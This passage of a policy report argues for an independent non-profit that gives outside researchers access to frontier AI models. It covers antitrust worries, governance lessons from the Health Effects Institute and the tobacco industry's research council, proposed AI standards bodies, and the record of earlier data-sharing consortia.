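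Other lawyers and officials are more sceptical of an exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce experts opposed a formal exemption, even though they were asked about agreed slowdowns, which are legally much riskier than researcher access. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver for safety talks, OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin.

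Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. FTC chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The supporters are not neutral either, since the lawyers who made the case in Just Security had helped develop the proposal behind the July bill.

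The distillation evidence applies poorly to an access scheme. To counter distillation, companies may have to agree on which customers to block, or on keeping new models from most customers for a time. A Chinese lab can copy whichever comparable model it can reach, so one company's limited release achieves little unless the others also limit theirs. Such agreements are joint refusals and output limits, the two riskiest functions in the first table. An access body, by contrast, would mainly make models available to more people. Antitrust fear can therefore explain why developers have not agreed on whom to block much better than it can explain why they have not agreed to let researchers in.

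Rivalry explains more of the lack of cooperation between developers than competition law does. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged jailbreaks under their 2025 agreement without waiting for a new law, so their lawyers can approve an arrangement when the companies want one. Each member also runs or could run its own researcher programme, which raises no antitrust question, yet these programmes are still limited.

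The legal risk increased in September 2026, when four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. Huamani reports that the complaint relies largely on public statements, including an essay by Amodei and the replies that other company leaders posted the same day. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but object to the companies doing so together. The court has not ruled on whether public agreement of this kind amounts to an illegal deal, but company lawyers now have another reason to discourage informal talks. The lawsuit also gives an access body reason to adopt a written charter, publish its minutes and have a lawyer at every meeting of members.

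The founders can find out whether antitrust law is the real obstacle. They could draft the charter, ask the Justice Department for a review letter while they negotiate the dues, and notify the agencies once the members sign. This would take several months and some legal fees. If the department objected, the founders would learn which of the scheme's rules to change. If it approved and a developer still refused to sign, the developer's reason would probably be something other than antitrust.

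## Choosing who runs the body and keeping it independent of its funders

The companies that pay for an access body have the most to lose from what its researchers publish, so its charter has to stop them from steering the research. Whether it can do so depends mainly on who picks the projects, who can delay a paper, who sees the findings first, how long the money lasts and who appoints the board. Two American organisations spent industry money on research for decades and handled these matters very differently.

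### The Health Effects Institute

By the late 1970s, American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had argued for years about how much vehicle exhaust harms people, and neither trusted research that the other had paid for. In 1980 they founded the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Boston, to produce evidence that both would accept. The EPA normally pays half of the core budget, and companies that sell vehicles and engines in the United States pay the rest. The institute's first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

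Neither funder has a seat on the board. Both can suggest topics, but a committee of outside scientists chooses and oversees the projects. A second committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, reviews the finished report and writes a commentary. The Institute publishes the report and commentary together whatever the study found, and takes no position on what regulators should do.

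A dispute in the late 1990s tested these safeguards. A Harvard team had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. A much larger study of American Cancer Society volunteers found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted areas. The EPA relied on both studies in 1997 when it set its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the Harvard team had promised its participants confidentiality.

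Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the Institute to arrange an independent check. The Institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a Canadian statistician, which worked with the confidential records without making them public. The team compared samples of the records with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculations. In 2000 it reported differences of 28% and 18%, slightly larger than the original ones. The link to fine particles mostly held when the team tested many other explanations, though it was weaker among better-educated people, and sulphur dioxide seemed to account for part of it.

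Carmakers had therefore helped to pay for a study that supported stricter rules on exhaust. The result suited the EPA, so on its own it doesn't show that the Institute would publish something the agency disliked. But in 2002 a Johns Hopkins University team that the Institute had funded to study 90 American cities found that the default settings of its statistical software had exaggerated its results. The estimated rise in daily deaths for each extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air fell from 0.41% to 0.21%. The Institute published the corrected analysis in 2003, while the EPA was reviewing its limits.

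The Institute could not make everyone accept the evidence. Opponents of the limits kept asking for the raw data, and in January 2021 the EPA itself adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data were not available. A court struck the rule down within a month.

Krewski's study is a close precedent for an access body. The people who held sensitive material would not release it, and their critics did not trust their account of it. Both sides had reason to trust the intermediary that chose the researchers and gave them access.

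### The Council for Tobacco Research

In December 1953, soon after a study showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and sought help from a public relations firm. The next month they announced in more than 400 newspapers that they would jointly fund research into smoking and health. The organisation they created, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, spent well over $200 million in about four decades.

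Its safeguards looked sound, since Clarence Cook Little, a cancer researcher and former university president, directed the science and a board of respected scientists reviewed the grant applications. Many of the grants paid for good research, but much of it concerned the basic biology of disease rather than whether smoking was harmful. The companies could then cite the programme as proof that they were still looking for the answer. In a survey of Council-funded scientists that Cummings and colleagues published in 1991, more than 90% of respondents believed that smoking caused serious and often fatal diseases.

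The companies could also bypass the scientific board. Bero and colleagues (1995) used internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson to show that lawyers chose some "special projects", partly to find evidence and friendly witnesses for lawsuits. Freddy Homburger, who exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke for the Council in the early 1970s, found growths that he considered early cancer. He later testified that the Council's representatives pressed him to use a milder term and warned that his funding would end if he refused.

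In 1998 the companies agreed to close the Council as part of their settlement with the American states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public, partly through the Council.

Peer review of grants did not protect the Council's research, because the companies controlled which questions it studied. The Health Effects Institute was better protected partly because its two funders wanted different answers, whereas the tobacco companies all wanted the same one. AI developers fall somewhere in between. A developer may be happy for researchers to find a flaw in a rival's model, but no developer wants a study showing that chatbots in general harm teenagers. A body funded only by developers would be under the most pressure on questions like that. If a government or a group of charities paid a third of the budget, the body would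 have a funder with a reason to want those questions studied.

### Five rules for the charter

Scientists who do not work for any member should choose the projects. Giving each member a veto would especially damage comparative studies, which need every member's models. If four members each independently vetoed a quarter of critical studies, only 32% would survive (0.75⁴). The tobacco case shows that influence over topics can do as much harm as a veto. Letting members vote on research topics helps attract them, but their votes should direct at most half of the research budget, and the scientists should allocate the rest.

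No member should be able to block a paper. A developer could have 30 days to read a draft, correct factual errors and mark details that would help an attacker, but the body's reviewers would decide which details to remove. The developer could also have up to 90 days from the first report of a flaw to repair it, after which the team could publish whether or not it was fixed. Google's Project Zero generally gives other companies the same 90 days to fix flaws it finds in their software. A company that disagreed with a paper could publish a reply beside it. Anthropic has already given METR's researchers deep access without keeping a veto, so at least one large developer can accept this rule.

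The body should also list every project publicly on the day it approves the project, with the expected date of the results, so that people would notice if one disappeared.

The developer of the affected model should see the findings first, because it has to make the repair. Other developers should hear about the method at the same time if it is dangerous and probably works on their models. Nobody else at a member company needs an early copy, and the body should record who has read each draft, because early readers could trade on the findings illegally. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported that Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. At that valuation, a paper that moved its share price by 1% would change the company's value by $13 billion.

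Some findings will be too dangerous to publish in full. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, recommend three disclosure tiers for a testing body: public ratings, findings that stay confidential to the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the tiers in place from the start because undefined national-security restrictions tend to expand. An access body could use the same tiers, as long as an independent reviewer assigns each paper to a tier and the public always learns that a study took place.

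Members should commit their money for several years. In the access example, three firms pay $10 million each, and the scheme stops if one of them leaves. With yearly dues, a firm angry about a paper could threaten to shut down the body by the following January. If each firm always had three years of dues pledged, the threat would take three years to carry out, and by then the paper would no longer be news. Nguyen and colleagues would also put money and model access in one agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

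Most of the board should be independent of the members. A board of nine could have two directors nominated by the developers, two by the government or charities that share the cost, and five by universities and scientific academies. Each director would serve a single five-year term, so none would depend on the companies for reappointment. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a public majority isn't enough by itself, because public members can develop their own conflicts of interest.

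The five independent directors should therefore hold no shares in a member company and take no job with one for two years after leaving. Banning anyone who has ever worked for a developer would go too far, since much of the expertise is inside the companies. The US government has had this problem with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for it. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic.

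### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The best-known plan for a joint body in late 2026 began with a July essay by Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted independent members to form the majority.

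OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the three companies hoped to start by early 2027. According to the fullest public summary of that report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' earlier promises into specific practices and decide who is qualified to audit them. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of that testing, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources.

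The group had also discussed possible leaders, including the former White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached all of them. Appointing Barnes or Christiano would reassure many safety researchers, but Christiano's seat on the foundation's board would be a conflict of interest under the rule above.

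The plan leaves out the features that make FINRA a regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, most brokers have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The three developers originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, while 李 points to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Nobody has said what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules. The companies had not announced a launch by early December 2026.

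The Authority's membership is also undecided. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but they could be included later if their models reach whatever threshold the Authority sets for a frontier model.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

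The accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. It watches for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks and tries to stop its models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
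3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could overlap with the Authority's work. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies already followed several of its recommendations. The accord may mainly make it harder for a signatory to stop following them.

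### Auditors are not researchers

Neither plan gives outside researchers any access. The accord requires an auditor or evaluator, and the Authority would set standards for them. An auditor answers a question that the company or the standard has already set, such as whether a filter for biological-weapons requests works as the company describes. The auditor's report goes to the company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to publish it. Researchers publish their findings. They might ask whether users can get past the filter by spreading a request over a long conversation, or study something no standard mentions, such as medical advice in Yoruba.

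Hassabis's essay comes closest to covering researchers. It encourages frontier developers to provide enough resources for safety research and imagines a range of outside auditors helping to develop new tests. University teams could qualify as auditors, but they would be working on the Authority's tests, and nothing in the essay entitles them to study their own questions.

The plans could still help an access body, because companies could reuse much of what they set up for auditors to serve researchers. The Authority could help more directly by making researcher access one of its standards. A developer would then have to offer the minimum specification to researchers the access body approved, and the Authority would not have to run the scheme itself.

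### The argument over self-regulation

Supporters of an industry-run body point to the industry's money and expertise. Hassabis argues that the body needs substantial industry funding to hire world-class technical staff and pay for computing, and that its tests could change as often as every quarter. Few laws can be updated that quickly. The idea has attracted people who seldom agree on AI policy. Kahn reports that Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall" and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it. David Sacks, who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Voluntary testing could also become compulsory later, by which time companies would have learned which tests work.

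An industry body may also be the most that Washington will accept for now, because the Trump administration has repeatedly ruled out a licensing system. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the right model but thinks it might be the closest thing available.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the firms that pay its bills, and Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said its fines are too low to change how large firms behave. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label brokerages as high-risk, it labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises in securities lawsuits, counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

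Others object to the voluntary basis, or to who takes part. Yoshua Bengio accepts the pragmatic case but wants a clear timetable for making the rules compulsory. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, described an earlier White House plan for testing as a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, though he agrees that AI needs guardrails.

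The critics have the stronger case on enforcement. An industry body with no supervisor or penalties depends on its members' goodwill, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how little that can achieve. But the supporters are right that outsiders cannot do this work without the companies' models, money and engineers.

An access body would not decide which models are safe or punish anyone, so it would be less prone to the failures that critics see in FINRA. It could fail less visibly, by funding sound research on questions harmless to its funders, as the Council for Tobacco Research did. Its rules for choosing research topics therefore matter more than powers to fine its members.

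### Four possible hosts

| Host | Likely board | Developers most likely to trust it | Researchers most likely to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | One representative of each member company | Its six members | Those who already work with the companies |
| Standards Authority | Undecided, perhaps with an independent majority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety evaluators, if respected scientists advise it |
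| Independent non-profit | Mostly outsiders, with a few company nominees | OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Most academics, including the industry's critics |
| Government institute | Officials, or advisers whom they appoint | Firms on good terms with that government | Specialists in weapons and cyberattacks |

The Frontier Model Forum could start soonest because it already manages a research fund and a secure channel for reporting flaws. But its board consists entirely of its members' representatives, so the companies under study would run the body that chose who studied them. A separate committee could pick the projects, but the board could abolish that committee. A professor who had published harsh criticism of Meta might reasonably decide not to apply.

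The Standards Authority could have a more independent board and stronger scientists. But as host, it would both approve models and support research that could discredit those approvals. If its own researchers broke the safeguards of a model it had approved, their paper would embarrass both the developer and the Authority. Developers might also refuse to give researchers deep access if the findings could lose them the Authority's approval. Cohere and the open-weight developers would have little reason to trust a body that three of their largest rivals had designed.

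A government institute does not need the developers' money, and it can handle secret material about weapons. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that it can select research projects on a large scale. But government priorities change. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and Kahn reports that the centre was thought to have lost influence in disputes within the administration. A few weeks later the White House finished a framework for voluntary model reviews but did not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Researchers abroad, or those who study how governments use AI, would have reason to worry about how a government institute would judge their applications.

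Companies are not always willing to rely on a government host either. Anthropic kept one of its models from the UK institute's testers in September 2026. But according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei has argued for a federal agency that could block a dangerous release from its first day. The company therefore does not object to government oversight in general. Hashim and colleagues report that California announced proposals in November that include independent monitors inside AI labs. The monitors would presumably work for the state, so, like auditors, they would not replace researchers who choose their own questions.

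An independent non-profit is the best choice because it is the only one of the four that could adopt all five rules without changing its purpose. It should be a new organisation, or one that does not test models itself, since a group like METR would be judging applications from its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic seem most likely to join early, because both have already given outside testers unusual access. Google might follow, but Meta's record of joint work gives less reason to expect it to join. The non-profit would need perhaps a year to hire security staff and persuade companies that their models were safe with it. Meanwhile, it could start with shared vetting and research on released models.

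The other three could support it without controlling it. The Forum could pass its urgent flaw reports to developers, the Standards Authority could require researcher access, and a government could pay a share of the budget. Nguyen and colleagues propose that industry money should not pay for writing safety standards, and the same rule suits the minimum specification. If the government's share paid for the drafting, members could still comment on the draft but would not employ the people who wrote it.

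The charter should also name another independent organisation to take over if the non-profit closes, as the Meridian Institute did, and require that any remaining money and unpublished research go to that organisation.

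## Keeping members in: how earlier data-sharing consortia fared

Even if a charter protects researchers from interference, they will have nothing to study if companies stop supplying models or data. The best evidence of how likely that is comes from four organisations through which companies shared other sensitive material: Facebook's records of what people read, Twitter's files on propaganda campaigns, drug companies' clinical trials, and technology firms' lists of terrorist videos. In 2026 only the organisation for terrorist videos was clearly growing.

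### Social Science One

In 2018, professors Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to give researchers data on how Facebook affects elections. They designed it days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had passed Facebook users' data to a political consultancy. The scandal meant Facebook needed to regain public trust, but it also gave the company a new reason to be wary of academics.

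*A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) describes dividing the academics into two groups. A commission of senior scholars signed confidentiality agreements, could see whatever it needed inside Facebook, and gave up the right to publish from what it saw. Other researchers could apply for a prepared dataset and publish without asking Facebook. The company had a say in the broad topic but not in which researchers got the data. If Facebook broke the agreement, the commission had to tell the public.

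Eight foundations with very different politics, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, pooled their money to pay for the research so that no donor financed a study alone. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, organised the peer review and paid the grants.

The main dataset was to cover web links shared on Facebook, with figures on what kinds of people saw, clicked and shared each one. The founders expected to release it in two months, but it took twenty. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily mainly blame Facebook's increasingly cautious reading of privacy law, disagreements between its departments, and its lack of secure systems for sharing data. They thought the company's lawyers were wrong, but conceded that Facebook had just paid a $5 billion fine and would have to pay any future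 fine itself. The two sides eventually settled on differential privacy, a method that adds noise to the data and that the Christchurch Call pilots also used.

The delay mainly hurt the researchers. In *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, Nelson (2019) reported the funders' finding that 83 scholars had won grants but received only part of the data, which made some of their projects impossible. The funders recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not deliver by 30 September. Facebook released a reduced dataset in 2019 covering about 32 million links, but according to Social Science One, it included only how often people had shared each link publicly.

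The foundations stopped paying at the end of the year. The Hewlett Foundation cited "technical and legal complexities", while Social Science One and Facebook described the support in a joint statement as a "planned one year term". Both accounts may be true, but the funders had said in August that they might extend their support if the full data arrived, so the delay is probably why they didn't.

The founders had promised to tell the public if Facebook fell short, and they did so in December 2019, when Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* complained that academics still had nothing "approaching adequate data access". Two months later Facebook released a dataset of 38 million links and more than 10 trillion numbers. The complaint may have helped, although the privacy work was nearly finished by then. The funders' deadline had been a weak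 threat because enforcing it hurt the researchers rather than Facebook.

The project continued on a small endowment at Harvard. In 2020 Social Science One announced that Persily was stepping down to work on that year's American election. By 2021 more than 90 universities had signed Facebook's data agreement, according to Social Science One's *Request for Proposals* (2021), which offered access but no grants.

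Then, in September 2021, Facebook admitted that the data it had given researchers left out American users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users in the country. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, had spotted the problem, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). By then some researchers had worked with the data for about two years.

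In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated a study that they had published only weeks before the announcement. Their estimate of fake news's share of clicks in the dataset fell from 10% to 7%. In a separate representative sample, the share of Facebook clicks was 2.5%. The dataset's figure was higher because Social Science One left out links that people had publicly shared fewer than 100 times. The error that left half the country out of the dataset had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests an accident. Nobody outside the company noticed it for two years.

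A month later Persily told the US Senate that the law should force platforms to share data. In *Testimony of Professor Nathaniel Persily* (2021), he proposed that outsiders should be able to analyse the same data as a platform's own staff. Platforms would have to document how they assembled each dataset and would pay fines for misrepresenting it.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, still offered the dataset through Social Science One in November 2025, according to its *Other research tools and data catalogue* (2025), but the data stopped in October 2022. Facebook kept its promises about independence throughout, never picking the researchers or reviewing their papers in advance. The agreement failed to secure the supply of data, and it set no penalty if Facebook fell short.

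### Twitter's Moderation Research Consortium

Twitter was the only company in its consortium, and the other members were researchers. It launched a pilot in early 2022, after years of criticism over Russian interference in the 2016 US election. When Twitter caught a government running fake accounts, it removed them and gave the researchers data on the accounts' activity. Twitter staffed the work with 10 to 15 of its own employees.

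By 27 October 2022, when Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter had accepted about 50 researchers into its research consortium and was preparing at least a dozen new datasets. Three months later, Dang (2023) reported for Reuters in *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* that nearly all of the consortium's staff were gone. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had published at least three papers from the data, had heard nothing since mid-November and had no one left to contact.

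Nobody formally closed the consortium, and researchers could still use the data that Twitter had already released. There is no public sign that the company, now called X, has revived it.

Outside pressure came too late to help the consortium. Twitter had signed a voluntary agreement with the EU in June 2022 that included sharing data with researchers. Its former head of trust and safety, Yoel Roth, told Dang that the consortium was a key part of the plan to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act. That law lets the EU fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, but it did not take full effect until early 2024, more than a year after most of the staff had left.

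### ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com

In May 2013 the British drug company GSK opened a website where researchers could apply for data on individual participants in its clinical trials. Other drug companies soon joined and shared the costs. By July 2017, 13 companies had listed more than 3,460 trials, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *CSDR Expands Access to Data from 3,460 Clinical Trials* (2017).

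This platform is the closest precedent for a pooled scheme, because researchers could request data from several competing firms with one application form. A secretariat at the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, checked the applications with the companies, and then an independent panel reviewed them. The platform's *Metrics* (2024) page covers every proposal from May 2013 to spring 2024.

| Stage | Proposals that reached it |
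|---|---|
| Submission | 757 |
| Basic requirements met | 593 |
| Panel's approval | 484 |
| Signed data agreement | 384 |
| Data ready to use | 374 |
| Publication | 129 |

About half of the proposals ended with usable data. The secretariat and the panel rejected 117 or asked for them to be resubmitted, but 218 other applicants withdrew or stopped replying before their data was ready. Delay may explain some of these dropouts. The platform timed four of the proposals submitted in 2021 through to data access, and they took an average of 5.5 months. One of the main causes of delay was that lawyers at the applicants' own universities had to review the agreement.

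The record offers some reassurance to AI developers that worry about pooled researcher access. Only two of the 757 proposals failed because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. Pink Sheet's *Open Trial Databases Not Widely Popular* reported a Duke University analysis of three trial databases, which found that few researchers wanted to recheck a company's results. AI researchers are likely to be more adversarial, since many apply in order to break safeguards. Of the 735 proposals submitted since 2014, 135 asked for data from more than one company, so there was demand for the comparisons that only a pool makes easy.

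Companies could choose which trials to list, and their choices varied widely. Up to September 2022, the companies turned down 1,034 of the 1,791 requests researchers made about unlisted trials. GSK refused 28% of the requests it received and the Japanese company Eisai refused 91%, but both counted as members in good standing.

The platform appears to have declined since then. It listed 3,072 trials in April 2024, fewer than in 2017. Researchers sent about 80 proposals a year up to mid-2017 and about 63 a year after that. The figures cover "previous and current" members, so some companies had left. The page is supposed to be updated monthly, but its latest proposal counts date from spring 2024.

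Meanwhile Vivli, a rival platform, has grown. By October 2026 it had 59 data contributors and 8,711 studies, and had approved 1,054 of 2,233 requests (Vivli, 2026). Lilly and Roche, both on the older platform's list of sponsors, now also supply data for research through Vivli (Vivli, *2026 publications*, 2026). The older platform's decline therefore did not end the sharing of trial data, and researchers could request data elsewhere.

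Drug companies also remain under pressure to be open about their trials. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration wrote to drug developers about unpublished trial results, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. The letters concern summaries of results, not patient records, but a company that hides its summaries will find it awkward to refuse requests for patient records.

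### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist images, videos and documents. When one member finds a video of an attack, it can add the video's hash to the database. If somebody uploads the same video to another member's site, that site's software finds the match, and the company decides under its own rules what to do. The members share no information about users with each other.

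A small company thus benefits from the work of moderators at much larger ones. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) states that the database holds about 2.4 million fingerprints of 408,000 distinct items, and names 23 services that use it or are connecting to it. Membership had grown from four companies to 39 by the end of 2025, with TikTok and Anthropic joining that year.

The founding companies on GIFCT's board have provided its operating budget, much as Olson and Zeckhauser would have predicted for the largest members of an alliance. In 2025 GIFCT made dues compulsory to spread the cost more fairly. Contributions came to $3.76 million that year, and spending to $3.24 million. Members also elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026, which gave smaller firms a say at about the time they had to start paying dues.

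GIFCT also survived the departure of X, one of its founders. According to a Sunday Times story relayed by Khaleej Times, some members worried in 2024 that X's seat on the board was damaging the group's credibility because of posts by Hamas on X. X left in 2025, saying it wanted to focus on its own safety work. Membership still rose by six that year, and GIFCT's *News & Updates* (2026) reports that it coordinated members' responses to attacks in Canada and Germany in summer 2026.

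Outside researchers cannot use GIFCT's database, which is open only to member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement. Critics have long complained that nobody else can check whether it includes lawful material, such as news footage. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes recommendations from START, an American research consortium on terrorism, for making the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT promised to carry them out during 2025. Even members seldom check each other's work. At the end of 2025, only about 2% of the fingerprints had any feedback.

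GIFCT does fund academics but, like the AI Safety Fund, does not give them access. In 2025 it spent $391,669, or 17% of its programme budget, on a research network at King's College London that studies how extremists use technology.

### What separates the survivors

| | Social Science One | Twitter's consortium | ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com | GIFCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms supplying data | One | One | 13 in 2017 | Some of its 39 members |
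| Supply | Voluntary, with a duty to announce failures | Voluntary | Voluntary, trial by trial | Voluntary |
| Funding | Foundations for about a year, then a small endowment | Twitter's own budget | Member companies | Founders, with compulsory dues since 2025 |
| Gain to the companies | Reputation | Reputation, and help with EU rules | Shared vetting and credit for openness | Faster detection of terrorist material |
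| Outside pressure | Strong, but privacy law pushed the other way | Strong, but the law was not yet in force | Steady, from regulators and medical journals | Steady, from governments |
| Position in 2026 | Offers data that ends in 2022 | Lapsed | Apparently fading | Growing |

The number of suppliers makes the clearest difference. Twitter's change of owner stopped a consortium that relied on Twitter alone, whereas GIFCT lost Twitter and kept growing. An access body with four developers would survive the loss of one model much more easily than Social Science One could survive trouble at Facebook. But it would need spare funders as well as spare models, since the three-firm coalition in the access example could not survive losing a member.

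Private gain also seems to matter. GIFCT's members use its database every day to do a job they would otherwise have to do alone. The other three mainly offered their companies a better reputation, which is worth less once the scandal that prompted the sharing has faded or a new owner doesn't care about it. This is awkward for an access body, because GIFCT has done best while giving outsiders the least access.

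The length of funding explains less about how these consortia fared than one might expect. Social Science One made its largest release after its foundations had left, because Facebook's lawyers and engineers, not a lack of grants, had held it up. GIFCT's founders supported it for years without compulsory dues, and SEMATECH's members paid in more after their federal subsidy ended. Long funding probably still helps researchers, who cannot hire staff for a project that may close within a year.

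Outside pressure helped drug companies keep sharing data, perhaps because the whole industry faced it for many years. Facebook and Twitter also faced intense pressure, but Facebook's lawyers thought sharing data was riskier than withholding it, and Twitter's new owner cut the staff before anyone could be penalized under the Digital Services Act. That law now requires Meta to give vetted researchers certain data, which is roughly what Persily concluded was necessary.

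Four cases that differ in so many ways cannot settle much, because several explanations fit them equally well. Both single-company consortia involved social media firms in political trouble, and GIFCT's members mostly share with each other, which is easier than letting in critics. None of the four bound its companies to a fixed supply of data, with penalties for falling short, so they cannot show whether binding terms would have worked. All four are also well known, and including obscure consortia might change the comparison.

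### Warning signs, and the contract terms that match them

Outsiders could see most of these declines before they were complete. Researchers can watch for the same signs in an access body, and its members can write a remedy for each into their contract.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines slip again and again | Social Science One's two months became twenty | A delivery date, with a charge for each month of delay |
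| The material gets older or scarcer | Facebook's data ends in 2022, and the drug companies' platform lists fewer trials | A maximum age for models, and a minimum number of them |
| Nobody has renewed the money | The foundations left Social Science One | A decision on renewal at least a year before funding ends |
| The staff leave | Twitter's consortium lost nearly everyone in three months | A named contact, whom the company must replace within 30 days |
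| Reports stop | The drug platform's monthly figures stop in 2024 | A quarterly count of requests, approvals and refusals from every member |
| Researchers have to pay more or ask the company directly | Meta's newer research tools | Six months' notice of new fees, and no company veto over applicants |

In August 2024 Meta switched off CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, and replaced it with the Meta Content Library, which has fewer functions and excludes most media companies, according to heise online's *Final end*. Since December 2025, researchers have had to apply for access to the library's API through Meta's own portal. SOMAR (2026), a University of Michigan archive that provides secure access to social media data, now charges new users $1,000 to start and $371 a month, so the first year costs $5,452, a serious obstacle for a doctoral student. The fees keep the archive running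 and are not a sign of bad faith, but they leave researchers paying for access that Meta doesn't fund.

A single sign may mean little. The drug platform's out-of-date page, for example, could be simple neglect. Two or three signs together would justify the access body's board in formally questioning the company and asking it to answer publicly.

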